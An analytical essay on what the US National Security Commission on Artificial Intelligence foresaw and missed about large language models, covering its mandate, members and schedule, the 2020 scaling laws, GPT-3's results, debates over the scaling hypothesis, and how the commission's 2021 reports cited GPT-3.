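# What the National Security Commission on AI foresaw and missed about large language models and scaling

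## The commission and its task, 2018 to 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an independent US body that advised the president and Congress on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2019 to 2021. Congress set it up in 2018 to work out what the country should do about AI to support its security and defence. The commission had 15 members and delivered its final report in March 2021. The report was 756 pages long, according to *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021).

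Ten months before the commission's final report, OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released GPT-3, a large language model. Such a program learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and people can then use it for many tasks. Twenty months after the report, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and soon most people who talked about "AI" meant systems of this kind. The commission wrote only a few sentences about them. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the final report's overview of the technology, has one sentence on programs that write almost like people and cites the GPT-3 paper only in a footnote to that sentence.

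The commission's failure to foresee more about large language models and scaling is odd, because it had plenty of expertise. Its members included senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. It worked for two years, and according to the *Preface* to its final report, its members and staff took part in "hundreds of discussions" with academics, companies, soldiers, diplomats and ethicists. Perhaps nobody could have known better in early 2021, or perhaps Congress had asked about something else. Both explanations depend on details of the law that created the commission, its members and its schedule.

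### What Congress asked for

The U.S. Congress created the commission in section 1051 of its annual defence policy act, the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*. President Donald Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics described Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind the commission.

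In that section Congress told the commission to consider the "methods and means" of advancing AI, machine learning and associated technologies to meet US security and defence needs. It listed ten topics, which the commission reprinted in the Federal Register's *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020): US competitiveness; ways to keep a technological advantage; what other countries were doing and investing; research funding; education and recruitment; the risks of military AI, including escalation; ethics; data standards and open training data; the evolution of AI and how to manage it; and anything else relevant to the common defence. The list included a topic on data but none specifically on computing power. The last two topics were broad enough that the commission could have written a chapter under either on where language models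 were heading.

Congress also defined AI for the commission, in five overlapping parts. The term covers:

- any artificial system that can work in varied and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and gets better with data;
- a system, in software, hardware or some other form, that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
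- a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks and cognitive architectures (programs modelled on the structure of the mind);
- a set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that perceives, plans, reasons and acts to reach its goals.

GPT-3 meets several parts of the definition because it is a neural network that learns from data and produces human-like communication. The definition does not distinguish systems built for one job from systems that can do many. Its wording therefore did not exclude language models from the commission's remit, but it gave the commission no reason to single them out.

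### The members

Members of Congress from both parties chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and cabinet secretaries chose the other three. In a signing statement, the White House (2018) welcomed the commission but said that a body with so many congressional appointees did not fit well "in the executive branch". The posts below come from NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*, an appendix to the final report, and the nominators come from a membership list NSCAI published.

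| Commissioner | Post or background | Nominator |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive and chairman of Google; co-founder of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R) |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Deputy secretary of defense, 2014–2017 | Sen. Jack Reed (D) |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R) |
| Steve Chien | Supervisor of the AI group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D) |
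| Mignon Clyburn | Former member of the Federal Communications Commission | Rep. Frank Pallone (D) |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a technology investor for US intelligence agencies | Sen. Mark Warner (D) |
| Kenneth Ford | Founder and chief executive of the Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President of Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R) |
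| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer of Microsoft | Rep. Adam Smith (D) |
| Andrew Jassy | Founder and chief executive of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business | Rep. Greg Walden (R) |
| Gilman Louie | Venture capitalist; first chief executive of In-Q-Tel | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| William Mark | Head of information and computing sciences at SRI International, a research institute | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
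| Jason Matheny | Founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; former director of IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence | Sen. Richard Burr (R) |
| Katharina McFarland | Former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R) |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud's AI division | Defense Secretary James Mattis |

Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore all held senior posts at companies that rent out computing power, which is relevant to both their expertise and possible conflicts of interest. No commissioner worked at OpenAI. Some commissioners had experience with language technology. Mark's division at SRI worked on speech and had spun off Siri, the company behind the voice assistant. Horvitz's biography from December 2018 lists natural language understanding among his research fields. That biography is among the internal papers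 that NSCAI (2020) released under the Freedom of Information Act to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had sued for them. Matheny's entry in the same papers describes earlier work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. His biography in the final report mentions only "Oxford University", but this difference may mean little, since the later entry is mostly a list of employers.

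A full-time staff did much of the work, along with people on loan from government departments. Their director, Bajraktari, wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* of "countless briefings", some of them classified, and of meetings with hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government. Nearly all of them agreed that AI was enormously powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use, but such agreement is not much help in deciding which branch of AI will matter most.

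### The calendar

GPT-3 appeared in the middle of the commission's work. The original plan, which survives in the internal papers, called for the final report in October 2020. Congress amended section 1051 in the following year's defence act, and by the spring of 2020 the deadline was March 2021. This gave the commissioners about ten months to absorb GPT-3, instead of the five they would have had under the original plan.

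The commissioners started in the spring of 2019 and sent Congress an initial report in July and an interim report in November. *Artificial Intel* (2019), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists five lines of effort in the interim report: research funding, the use of AI in national security missions, the recruitment and training of talent, the protection of US technology (hardware above all), and cooperation with other countries. The commission later raised ethics to a sixth. Most of these became chapters, or groups of chapters, in the final report, and much of its structure was therefore in place half a year before GPT-3 became public.

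In early 2020 the commission began to publish advice every quarter, explaining in its *First Quarter Recommendations* that a year's silence would not serve the national interest. On 28 May 2020, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-3, it asked the public for written comments by 30 September. The notice listed the ten topics from the law, seven principles from the interim report and 31 "judgments" under the six lines of effort. None of the 31 concerns language models or the prospect of AI with much broader abilities. That proves little by itself, because the commission had reached most of them in 2019. Still, the evolution of AI was among the ten topics, and anyone who thought GPT-3 important had four months to comment.

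A second interim report followed in October 2020. In January 2021 the commission published NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), which already had the technology overview and the chapters of the first part in their final order. The final version came out in March. On 12 March four commissioners presented it to two House subcommittees, and Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, promised to spend the commission's remaining months on getting its recommendations carried out. The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021, as Leishman (2021) had reported it would in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. The staff team continued at a new think tank funded by Schmidt.

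The commission left an unusually full public record for a body of its kind. It streamed five public plenary sessions totaling about 15 hours, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, and released over 2,500 pages in response to information requests.

### The final report and its warning

Schmidt and Work made headlines with a line in the opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They meant the government above all, which had a few small AI programmes and too few people who could build or buy the technology. It also relied on advanced chips made overwhelmingly at a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China. They wanted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

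The warning rested on the commissioners' convictions, set out in the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, that computers' growing ability to do work that had needed human intelligence was "world altering" and that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The two halves of the report follow from these convictions.

Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era" (chapters 1 to 8), covers new threats such as AI-assisted disinformation and cyber attacks, the Pentagon's digital foundations, warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, technical staff in government, and civil liberties. One chapter deals with "justified confidence", the commission's term for having good grounds to rely on an AI system before using it. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition" (chapters 9 to 16), covers a White House strategy, the competition for talent, research funding, intellectual property,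 chips, the protection of American technology, alliances, and related fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing. The chapters are followed by the "Blueprints for Action", which give detailed steps for each department, and by draft legislation that Congress could take up largely unchanged.

Judging by its contents page, NSCAI's *The Final Report* divides its subject by what government has to do, and no chapter is about a kind of AI system. A short overview before chapter 1 covers the technology itself, and a reader looking for the commissioners' views on language models has to start there.

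### Narrow AI, language models and general-purpose models

The commission mostly had narrow AI in mind, meaning systems built and trained for one task or a few related ones. For example, to make a program that finds ships in satellite photographs, developers collect thousands of photographs, pay people to mark the ships, and adjust the program until its answers match the marks. Examples with the right answer attached are called labelled data. The finished program may be better than a human analyst at finding ships, but it cannot summarise a cable, and training it to find aircraft would require a new set of marked photographs. In a footnote to the overview, NSCAI listed narrow tasks, poor transfer to related problems, and a need for large amounts of labelled data among the limitations of current machine learning.

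A language model learns differently, starting with ordinary, unlabeled text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The token that actually comes next serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the text at this stage. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If *p* was 0.5, the error is about 0.69. If *p* was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The training procedure slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network (GPT-3 has 175 billion), to lower the average error, and it repeats this across billions of tokens.

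To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Predicting the next token is in a sense a narrow task, but people can write many other tasks as text to continue. If a user types an English sentence followed by "In French:", a good continuation is a translation. If a user types a contract followed by "In short,", a good continuation is a summary. Nobody trained the model specifically for either. A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is one that people can use for many tasks like this without rebuilding it for each. The quality of the continuations depends heavily on the size of the model and of its training run, and researchers had begun to measure that dependence with formulas called scaling laws.

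The commissioners expected AI to affect everything. In the executive summary they wrote that AI was "not even comparable" to a general-purpose technology like electricity, meaning that it was bigger. Economists use that term for an invention that spreads through the whole economy. But the commissioners also called AI a "constellation of technologies", and the breadth they described came mostly from many applications, each with its own data and engineering. A single model that does many of those jobs can achieve the same breadth, but with different consequences for who builds AI, what it costs and who can misuse it.

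### Two dates for judging the report

A fair assessment of the final report compares each passage with what a careful reader of the published research could have known in January 2021 and with what had happened by December 2026. The commission should not be faulted for missing something that nobody had reason to expect until 2023, but the difficulty of forecasting does not excuse every miss. January 2021 is the right cut-off because the public draft dates from that month and the overview's footnotes record no visit to a web page after 7 January 2021. The same footnotes cite the 22 July 2020 version of the GPT-3 paper, so the commission had known of the paper for some time before it finished writing.

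The two checks can give different results. If most specialists shared a mistaken view in January 2021, the mistake reflects more on the field than on the commission. It reflects worse on the commission if the view already conflicted with a paper cited in its own footnotes.

Much of the final report consists of recommendations, which cannot be checked for accuracy as predictions can. They are better judged by whether the beliefs behind them held up and whether the money and effort would have gone to the right place. Wording that appears only in the January 2021 draft is attributed only to that draft, since the commissioners may have had reasons to drop it. All 15 commissioners had to accept the final report, so an omission is weak evidence about what any one of them believed.

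## What was known about scaling by January 2021

Most of the public evidence on scaling came from OpenAI. It built up between May 2018 and December 2020, and anyone could read it online before the commission finished its report.

### The growth of training runs

On 16 May 2018, three months before President Trump signed the law that created the commission, OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

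AlexNet, an image-recognition program from the start of the series, took two graphics chips five to six days to train, or about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go, took about 1,860. OpenAI made these rough estimates by counting the operations where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and an assumed efficiency of about a third. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

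Chips had improved, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth in computing used for the largest training runs to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The hardware for these runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so spending could still grow a lot. Cost and physical limits would eventually end the trend, but OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. It asked policymakers to prepare, and later to consider more funding for academic research, because some of the work was becoming too expensive for universities.

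The trend broke almost immediately. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued, the largest run would have grown about 130-fold in the two years between OpenAI's post and GPT-3. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* later found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten implied by the trend. A policymaker who extended OpenAI's line to January 2021 would have greatly overestimated the largest training runs. The slowdown is weak evidence about whether more compute would have helped, since it may only mean that nobody had yet chosen to pay for it.

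### The scaling laws

In January 2020 ten researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), which measured how extra compute affects a language model's performance. They trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. The smallest had under a thousand parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion. The training text, up to 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The researchers then measured each model's average error per token, the −ln *p* described earlier, on text they had held back from training.

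The error followed a power law in each of three quantities. Writing *L* for the average error, *N* for the number of parameters, *D* for the number of training tokens and *C* for the compute:

- *L* = (*N*₀/*N*)^0.076, when there is plenty of text and training time;
- *L* = (*D*₀/*D*)^0.095, when the model is large and text is scarce;
- *L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050, when compute is scarce and the developer divides it in the best way between a larger model and more text.

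The constants *N*₀, *D*₀ and *C*₀ depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more because they determine how quickly the loss falls as each quantity grows.

| What grows tenfold | Exponent | New error as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 80% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 89% |

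So ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Suppose a model starts with an average error of 2.2, about right for a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). This means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−2.2, or 11%. With ten times the compute, the error falls to 1.96 and the probability rises to 14%. With a hundred times the compute, roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the error is about 1.75 and the probability 17%. To halve the error, a developer would need 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

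These returns diminish steeply, and a reader could fairly have taken the paper as bad news for scaling, but they were also predictable. A company could train a set of small models cheaply, fit the line, and predict the score of a model a hundred times larger before paying for it. The size of a drop in error also doesn't show how much more a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements".

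The team also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes an apparent contradiction with the table, where extra text cuts the error more than extra parameters do. But the law for text applies to a model that has run out of new text. While text is plentiful, a larger model learns more from each token, so it is better to train a very large model and stop well before it has learned all it can. "Big models may be more important than big data", the team wrote. That advice was especially relevant to the commission, whose mandate listed data but not computing power. Other researchers revised it in 2022.

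Kaplan and colleagues had no theory that explained the laws, which made it hard to tell when to trust them. (*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear.) They also expected the laws to fail at some point, because text is not perfectly predictable and the error therefore cannot fall to zero. They calculated that the laws for compute and for text would start to contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, where the error would be about 1.7, but warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. They suggested that a model might by then have learned all the reliable information that text contains. GPT-3's training used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, already within a factor of three of the estimate.

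In October 2020 a largely overlapping team showed that the pattern also held beyond text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found power laws for images, video, pictures paired with text, and mathematical problems, each with an added constant for the error that no model can remove. When they adapted the image models to recognise objects, accuracy kept improving with model size even after the error on the original task had levelled off.

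### GPT-3

OpenAI used the scaling laws to plan its next language model, GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its type and over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Two of the scaling-law researchers, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had predicted that language models would keep improving up to this size.

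The team trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after software had filtered out low-quality and duplicate pages. Another 22% came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia.

The paper's main claim was that people could use the model for a new task without training it again. The usual method in 2020 was fine-tuning, in which developers trained a language model further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues instead put between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task into the model's input, added a new case, and let the model continue the text. This is called few-shot testing, and it does not change the model's parameters. With one example the method is called one-shot, and with only an instruction it is called zero-shot.

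| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: predict the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0%, best earlier system |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge questions | 71.2% | 68.0%, a fine-tuned system that could look up documents |
| Analogy questions from the old SAT college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57%, average college applicant |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | under 10%, the version with 13 billion parameters |
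| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 51.4% | 50%, guessing |

Before GPT-3 appeared, other researchers had noticed that doubling the size of the best model raised its LAMBADA score by only 1.5 percentage points, and had concluded that adding hardware and data "is not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the old record by 8 points without examples, and gained another 10 when given examples, which showed that the answer had to be a single word. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that a bug had left some test passages in the training text, including some from LAMBADA, but GPT-3 scored almost the same on passages it had not seen.

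The addition result gives a better idea of what was new. The team trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The second largest got two-digit sums right only about half the time and longer ones almost never. The largest was always right with two digits, usually right with three and right about a quarter of the time with four. Nobody had trained it to add. To check whether it had memorised the answers, the team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found 17. Many of GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failures to carry a one.

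GPT-3's news articles got the most attention, and they are what the commission cited the paper for. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines from a news website and had models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words for them. They then showed about 80 Americans per model a mixture of these and the real articles. Participants judged correctly 86% of the time when the machine-written articles came from a deliberately bad model, 76% with the smallest normal model, and 52% with GPT-3, where guessing gives 50%. A smaller trial with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. However, the researchers had told participants not to look anything up. GPT-3 also had no access to the facts behind the headlines, so its articles could not be relied on as news.

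The same paper described GPT-3's weaknesses. The model repeated and contradicted itself over long passages, had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and did little better than chance on several tests that involved comparing two sentences.

#### How much compute GPT-3 took

The training compute follows from two numbers in the paper. For each token, the computer multiplies and adds once for every parameter, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which brings the total to about three times as much, or six operations per parameter per token. With 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

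6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

Training the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 1.3-billion-parameter version, close to GPT-2 in size, took 27.5. OpenAI estimated that the full model, once trained, used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth a few cents, to generate 100 pages.

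Brown and colleagues plotted the error of all eight models against compute. The points stayed close to the power law for another hundredfold increase in compute beyond the range Kaplan and colleagues had measured, though Brown's group thought there might be a slight bend at the top.

### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling laws are about prediction error. The scaling hypothesis is the broader claim that making existing methods larger will by itself produce much more general abilities, perhaps up to human level. Its fullest statement in 2020 was *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern first posted in the month GPT-3 came out and has revised since.

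Gwern had expected the gains from scaling to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not faded with GPT-3, which was nearly twice that size. GPT-3 was also far from the best model that anyone could have built, since it used a 2018 design, learned only from text, and could not process images or act in the world. Gwern argued that if such a crude system could learn new tasks from a few examples, better and larger ones would do much more.

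The essay also argues that a network short of data or parameters can reduce its error most easily by memorising or by picking up superficial patterns. But the web contains too many sums for a model to memorise. With enough data and parameters, a compact procedure for adding predicts the next token better than any list of answers, so training will favour it. The same would apply to grammar, translation, reasoning and even learning a new task from examples, because text is full of all of them. GPT-3's arithmetic fits this explanation, but its accuracy fell from 80% on three-digit sums to about 25% on four-digit ones, which shows that whatever procedure it had found was incomplete.

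Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, which was extraordinary for machine learning but trivial for a government, and thought that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million.

Scaling had few supporters. By Gwern's account, GPT-3's announcement drew remarkably little interest from researchers, many of whom thought it absurd to spend more on larger models. *The Bitter Lesson*, an earlier essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, had supported the idea. It argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that used more computation had always beaten methods that built in human knowledge.

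### The case against

In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) quoted Sutton's essay and disagreed with it. He argued that Sutton's examples, such as Go and speech recognition, are closed problems with a fixed set of possibilities, whereas understanding a news story or working out how to repair a damaged spacecraft is open-ended, and no amount of practice covers every case.

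Marcus had tested GPT-2 and found that it gave the right kind of answer but got it wrong. Told that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not picked them up, it placed them "at my mom's house". Told that there were six frogs on a log, that two left and three joined, it counted seventeen. Marcus argued that the model fails in these cases because it has learned which words tend to go together but has no internal model of the situation, such as a record of where the clothes are, that it can update as the story goes on. He thought more data would probably not help. Google's chatbot Meena, trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2, named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite within a few lines.

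A toy example shows why Marcus expected the problem to persist. A simple neural network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but every number in its training set ends in 0. Given 1111, it answers 1110, because it has learned that the last digit is always 0. A person sees at once that the rule is to copy the number. Marcus therefore wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world, and thought AI would never become reliable without something of this kind.

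The disagreement is over whether such errors are a fixed feature of the method or shrink as models grow. GPT-3 provided a test three months after Marcus's paper, with mixed results. Arithmetic, which a model without any grasp of number should not have been able to do, went from almost nothing to fairly good between the two largest versions. On one of the hardest tests of whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller version scored at chance, about 33%, and GPT-3 reached 40%, which can be read as early progress or as failure, depending on the reader's prior view. On the test of word meanings, GPT-3 still scored at chance. Marcus's argument also does not rule out that broader training data could remedy the toy network's problem, since a model that has seen most of the public web will meet fewer questions unlike anything in its training.

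Other critics were more concerned with the drawbacks of scaling than with whether it would work. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and McMillan-Major, 2021) urged the field to look for research directions other than ever larger models. People tend to read meaning into fluent text even when there is none, which can mislead researchers as well as the public. Bender and colleagues also argued that competing for high scores on standard tests draws effort away from work that might lead to real language understanding.

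The paper appeared in March 2021, the same month as the commission's final report, but its argument was public by early December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's team on AI ethics, announced on 2 December that the company had fired her after a dispute over the paper. Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots*, which collects press coverage of the paper, lists articles about its contents from 3 and 4 December. The following week, according to Tech Brew (2021), online searches for "large language models" jumped from zero. The commission published its draft in January 2021.

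### What a careful reader could infer, and what nobody knew

By January 2021 a reader of these papers could have concluded that one program, trained once on unlabelled text, could do dozens of language tasks, sometimes better than systems trained on thousands of labelled examples for each. This is hard to reconcile with the footnote in which NSCAI described machine learning as narrow and dependent on labelled data. The footnote was accurate about most systems that companies and governments used in 2020, but GPT-3 was already an exception.

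Others drew the lesson at about the same time, without using secret information. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) came out in February and records a discussion among experts. Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from a larger model and more text, and several expected the trend to continue for much larger models. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field that policymakers read, came out in March, the same month as the commission's report. It describes GPT-3's "surprising behavior" and charts how accuracy rises with the number of parameters.

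A reader could also have estimated the size and cost of the next improvement. If the compute law held, a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have an error about 21% lower, the same proportional step as from GPT-2 to GPT-3. At the $5 million estimate for GPT-3, and with no improvement in chips or methods, it would cost about $500 million, which is a lot for a company but not for a defence ministry. So it was reasonable to expect that someone could buy another improvement of that size within a few years, and that only a few organisations could afford to.

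*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) plotted the test scores of GPT-3's eight versions against their prediction error and used the scaling laws to extend the lines. Scores on most kinds of test improved at similar rates. Finnveden thought that a model scoring near the maximum on these tests could be adapted fairly easily to customer service, scheduling, routine programming, and finding and summarising papers, but would probably still be much worse than people at many important tasks. The method was reasonable. In later back-tests, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* found that compute predicts average scores moderately well and scores on single tasks less well.

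The scaling laws could not predict when particular abilities would appear. On arithmetic and unscrambling words, the smaller models made no progress and then the larger ones improved very fast, so someone who had seen only the small models would have had no reason to expect the improvement. Nobody in January 2021 could have used the scaling laws to say which professional tasks a model with an error of 1.4 could do, or how often it would get them wrong.

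It was also unclear whether the laws would hold at that size, since a run a hundred times larger would go far beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected trouble. Training text might also run short. Common Crawl held a little under a trillion words, by the estimate Finnveden used. Books, video and private email could add to that, but nobody had shown how much they would help. Brown and colleagues expected that pure next-word prediction would eventually "hit limits" and that developers would have to add something else. In the paper that the commission cited, they suggested learning from people's judgments, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and images. No one had yet tried these on a model as large as GPT-3.

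The hardest thing to foresee was how much money people would spend on training. The largest training runs had barely grown since AlphaGo Zero, and one company had produced nearly all the evidence that larger ones would be worthwhile. Even Gwern, who was more confident about scaling than almost anyone, thought GPT-3 was unlikely to make many organisations change their research plans, let alone set off an arms race.

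## What the report said about GPT-3 and more general AI

NSCAI cited the GPT-3 paper twice in its January 2021 draft, once to show how well machines had learned to write and once in a table of things AI could already do. It did not name GPT-3 or OpenAI in the text beside either citation. Between the two citations, the commission briefly discussed AI with broader abilities, which it treated as a distant research goal and did not connect with GPT-3.

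### The two citations

The first citation is in the "Age of Deployed AI" part of the technology overview. The commission argued there that abundant data, mature algorithms and widely available computing power had put AI within reach of people without technical training. It then cautioned that AI is difficult to forecast and gave language as its example. Five years earlier, it wrote, few people would have predicted systems whose writing was "almost indistinguishable from human prose". The commission kept this sentence word for word in the final report.

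This is a fair description of GPT-3's short news articles, which readers in the paper's trials could hardly tell from real ones. The "almost" matters because GPT-3's longer passages were weaker.

The writing trials were a side result, though, and the commission's sentence leaves out the paper's main finding, that one program could do new tasks after seeing a few examples. A senator or general who read only that sentence would have learned that computers now wrote well, but not that the same program answered trivia questions and did arithmetic, or that OpenAI had achieved this mainly by making an older program a hundred times larger.

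The same paragraph ends by forecasting "no AI slowdown in sight", which proved correct. This was a risky forecast in 2021, because enthusiasm for AI had collapsed before, in the 1970s and again around 1990, in periods known as AI winters. NSCAI based its forecast on a five-year rise in investment in AI companies and on worldwide spending on research and development of all kinds, which had reached almost $1.7 trillion a year. These figures were good grounds to expect more AI but did not indicate which kind, so the forecast would also have come true if language models had stalled and self-driving cars had taken off.

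The warning about forecasting fits poorly with the draft's introduction. The commission wrote there that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise", because Americans already felt its effects in daily life and could anticipate how research would turn into applications before they faced the full consequences for national security. Both statements can be true if laboratory surprises take many years to become products. That was a reasonable assumption for most machine learning, where each application needed its own data and engineering, but a worse one for GPT-3, because a user could try out a new application by typing a few examples. The commissioners were more modest in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, acknowledging "how much remains to be discovered" about AI and its uses.

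The second citation is in the draft's table of current AI applications, under natural language understanding, one of six areas. NSCAI wrote that recent systems produced human-like text for complex tasks, such as answering questions, writing something meaningful from "context clues", and generating code from verbal descriptions. Its footnote cites the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's home page and a September 2020 Business Insider article about a developer who had used OpenAI's tool to make an app that builds websites from a description of how they should work.

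This is the commission's most perceptive passage on language models. It shows that the commission knew in January 2021 that such a program could write code. Code runs nearly everything in the other five rows, from traffic planning to office automation, so a program that writes it could in principle help with all of them. But the table gives this no more weight than an entry about cameras that monitor cattle for illness. It also doesn't indicate that a single program had done all three language tasks.

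A count of terms shows that little of this appears in the draft's first 20 pages, which contain the introduction and nearly all of the technology overview.

| Term | Occurrences in the draft's first 20 pages |
|---|---|
| "GPT-3" | 1, inside a web address in a footnote |
| "OpenAI" | Only in two footnotes |
| "language models" | 2, both in the title of the GPT-3 paper |
| "scaling" | 0 |
| "more general AI" | 5, all on page 16 |
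| "artificial general intelligence" | 1 in the text, also on page 16 |

Such a count is crude, because the commission was writing for lawmakers and had good reason to leave out technical terms and product names. The introduction did list six Chinese firms, including Huawei, Baidu and SenseTime, as "national champion" companies that Beijing supports, but it did not name any American AI developer. The commission's example of a recent breakthrough was a computer's victory over a human at the board game Go. That was a clear case of narrow AI, since the winning program could not do anything else.

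### The forecast for the next decade

The commission expected AI research over the next ten years to focus mostly on building existing knowledge into AI systems, finding new ways for them to learn, and making them more robust, general and trustworthy. It repeated this forecast unchanged in its final report. Both versions list human-machine teaming, new ways of learning, edge computing and better reasoning as frontiers, followed by more general AI.

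In teaming, people and machines share a job. Researchers study questions such as when a machine should hand a decision back to a person and how far people should trust it. The commission expected progress in language to matter here, and its draft described work on systems that could summarise complicated material and "engage through human-like conversation". It also expected groups of machines to coordinate with each other. The passage on conversation is the closest the overview comes to describing ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than two years later. The commission was right that people would want to work with computers by talking to them. It presented conversation and summarising as abilities of the next generation of systems, although GPT-3 could already summarise a document.

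The commission expected new learning methods to reduce AI's dependence on "vast data sets", help systems with tasks "beyond their original scope" and lead towards common sense. But it confused labelled with unlabelled data. GPT-3 did handle tasks beyond its original scope with very few labelled examples, but only because OpenAI had first trained it on far more unlabelled text than its predecessors. The commission was right to expect broader abilities, but they came from using much more data, most of it unlabelled.

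For learning with few labels, NSCAI cited a 2007 conference paper on transfer learning from unlabelled data and "Learning with Less Labeling", a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Oddly, it did not cite the GPT-3 paper here, although that was by then the strongest example of the idea and the commission had cited it one page earlier for the model's prose. The commission also expected help from synthetic data, which developers generate by simulation so that a system can practise on situations missing from the real records.

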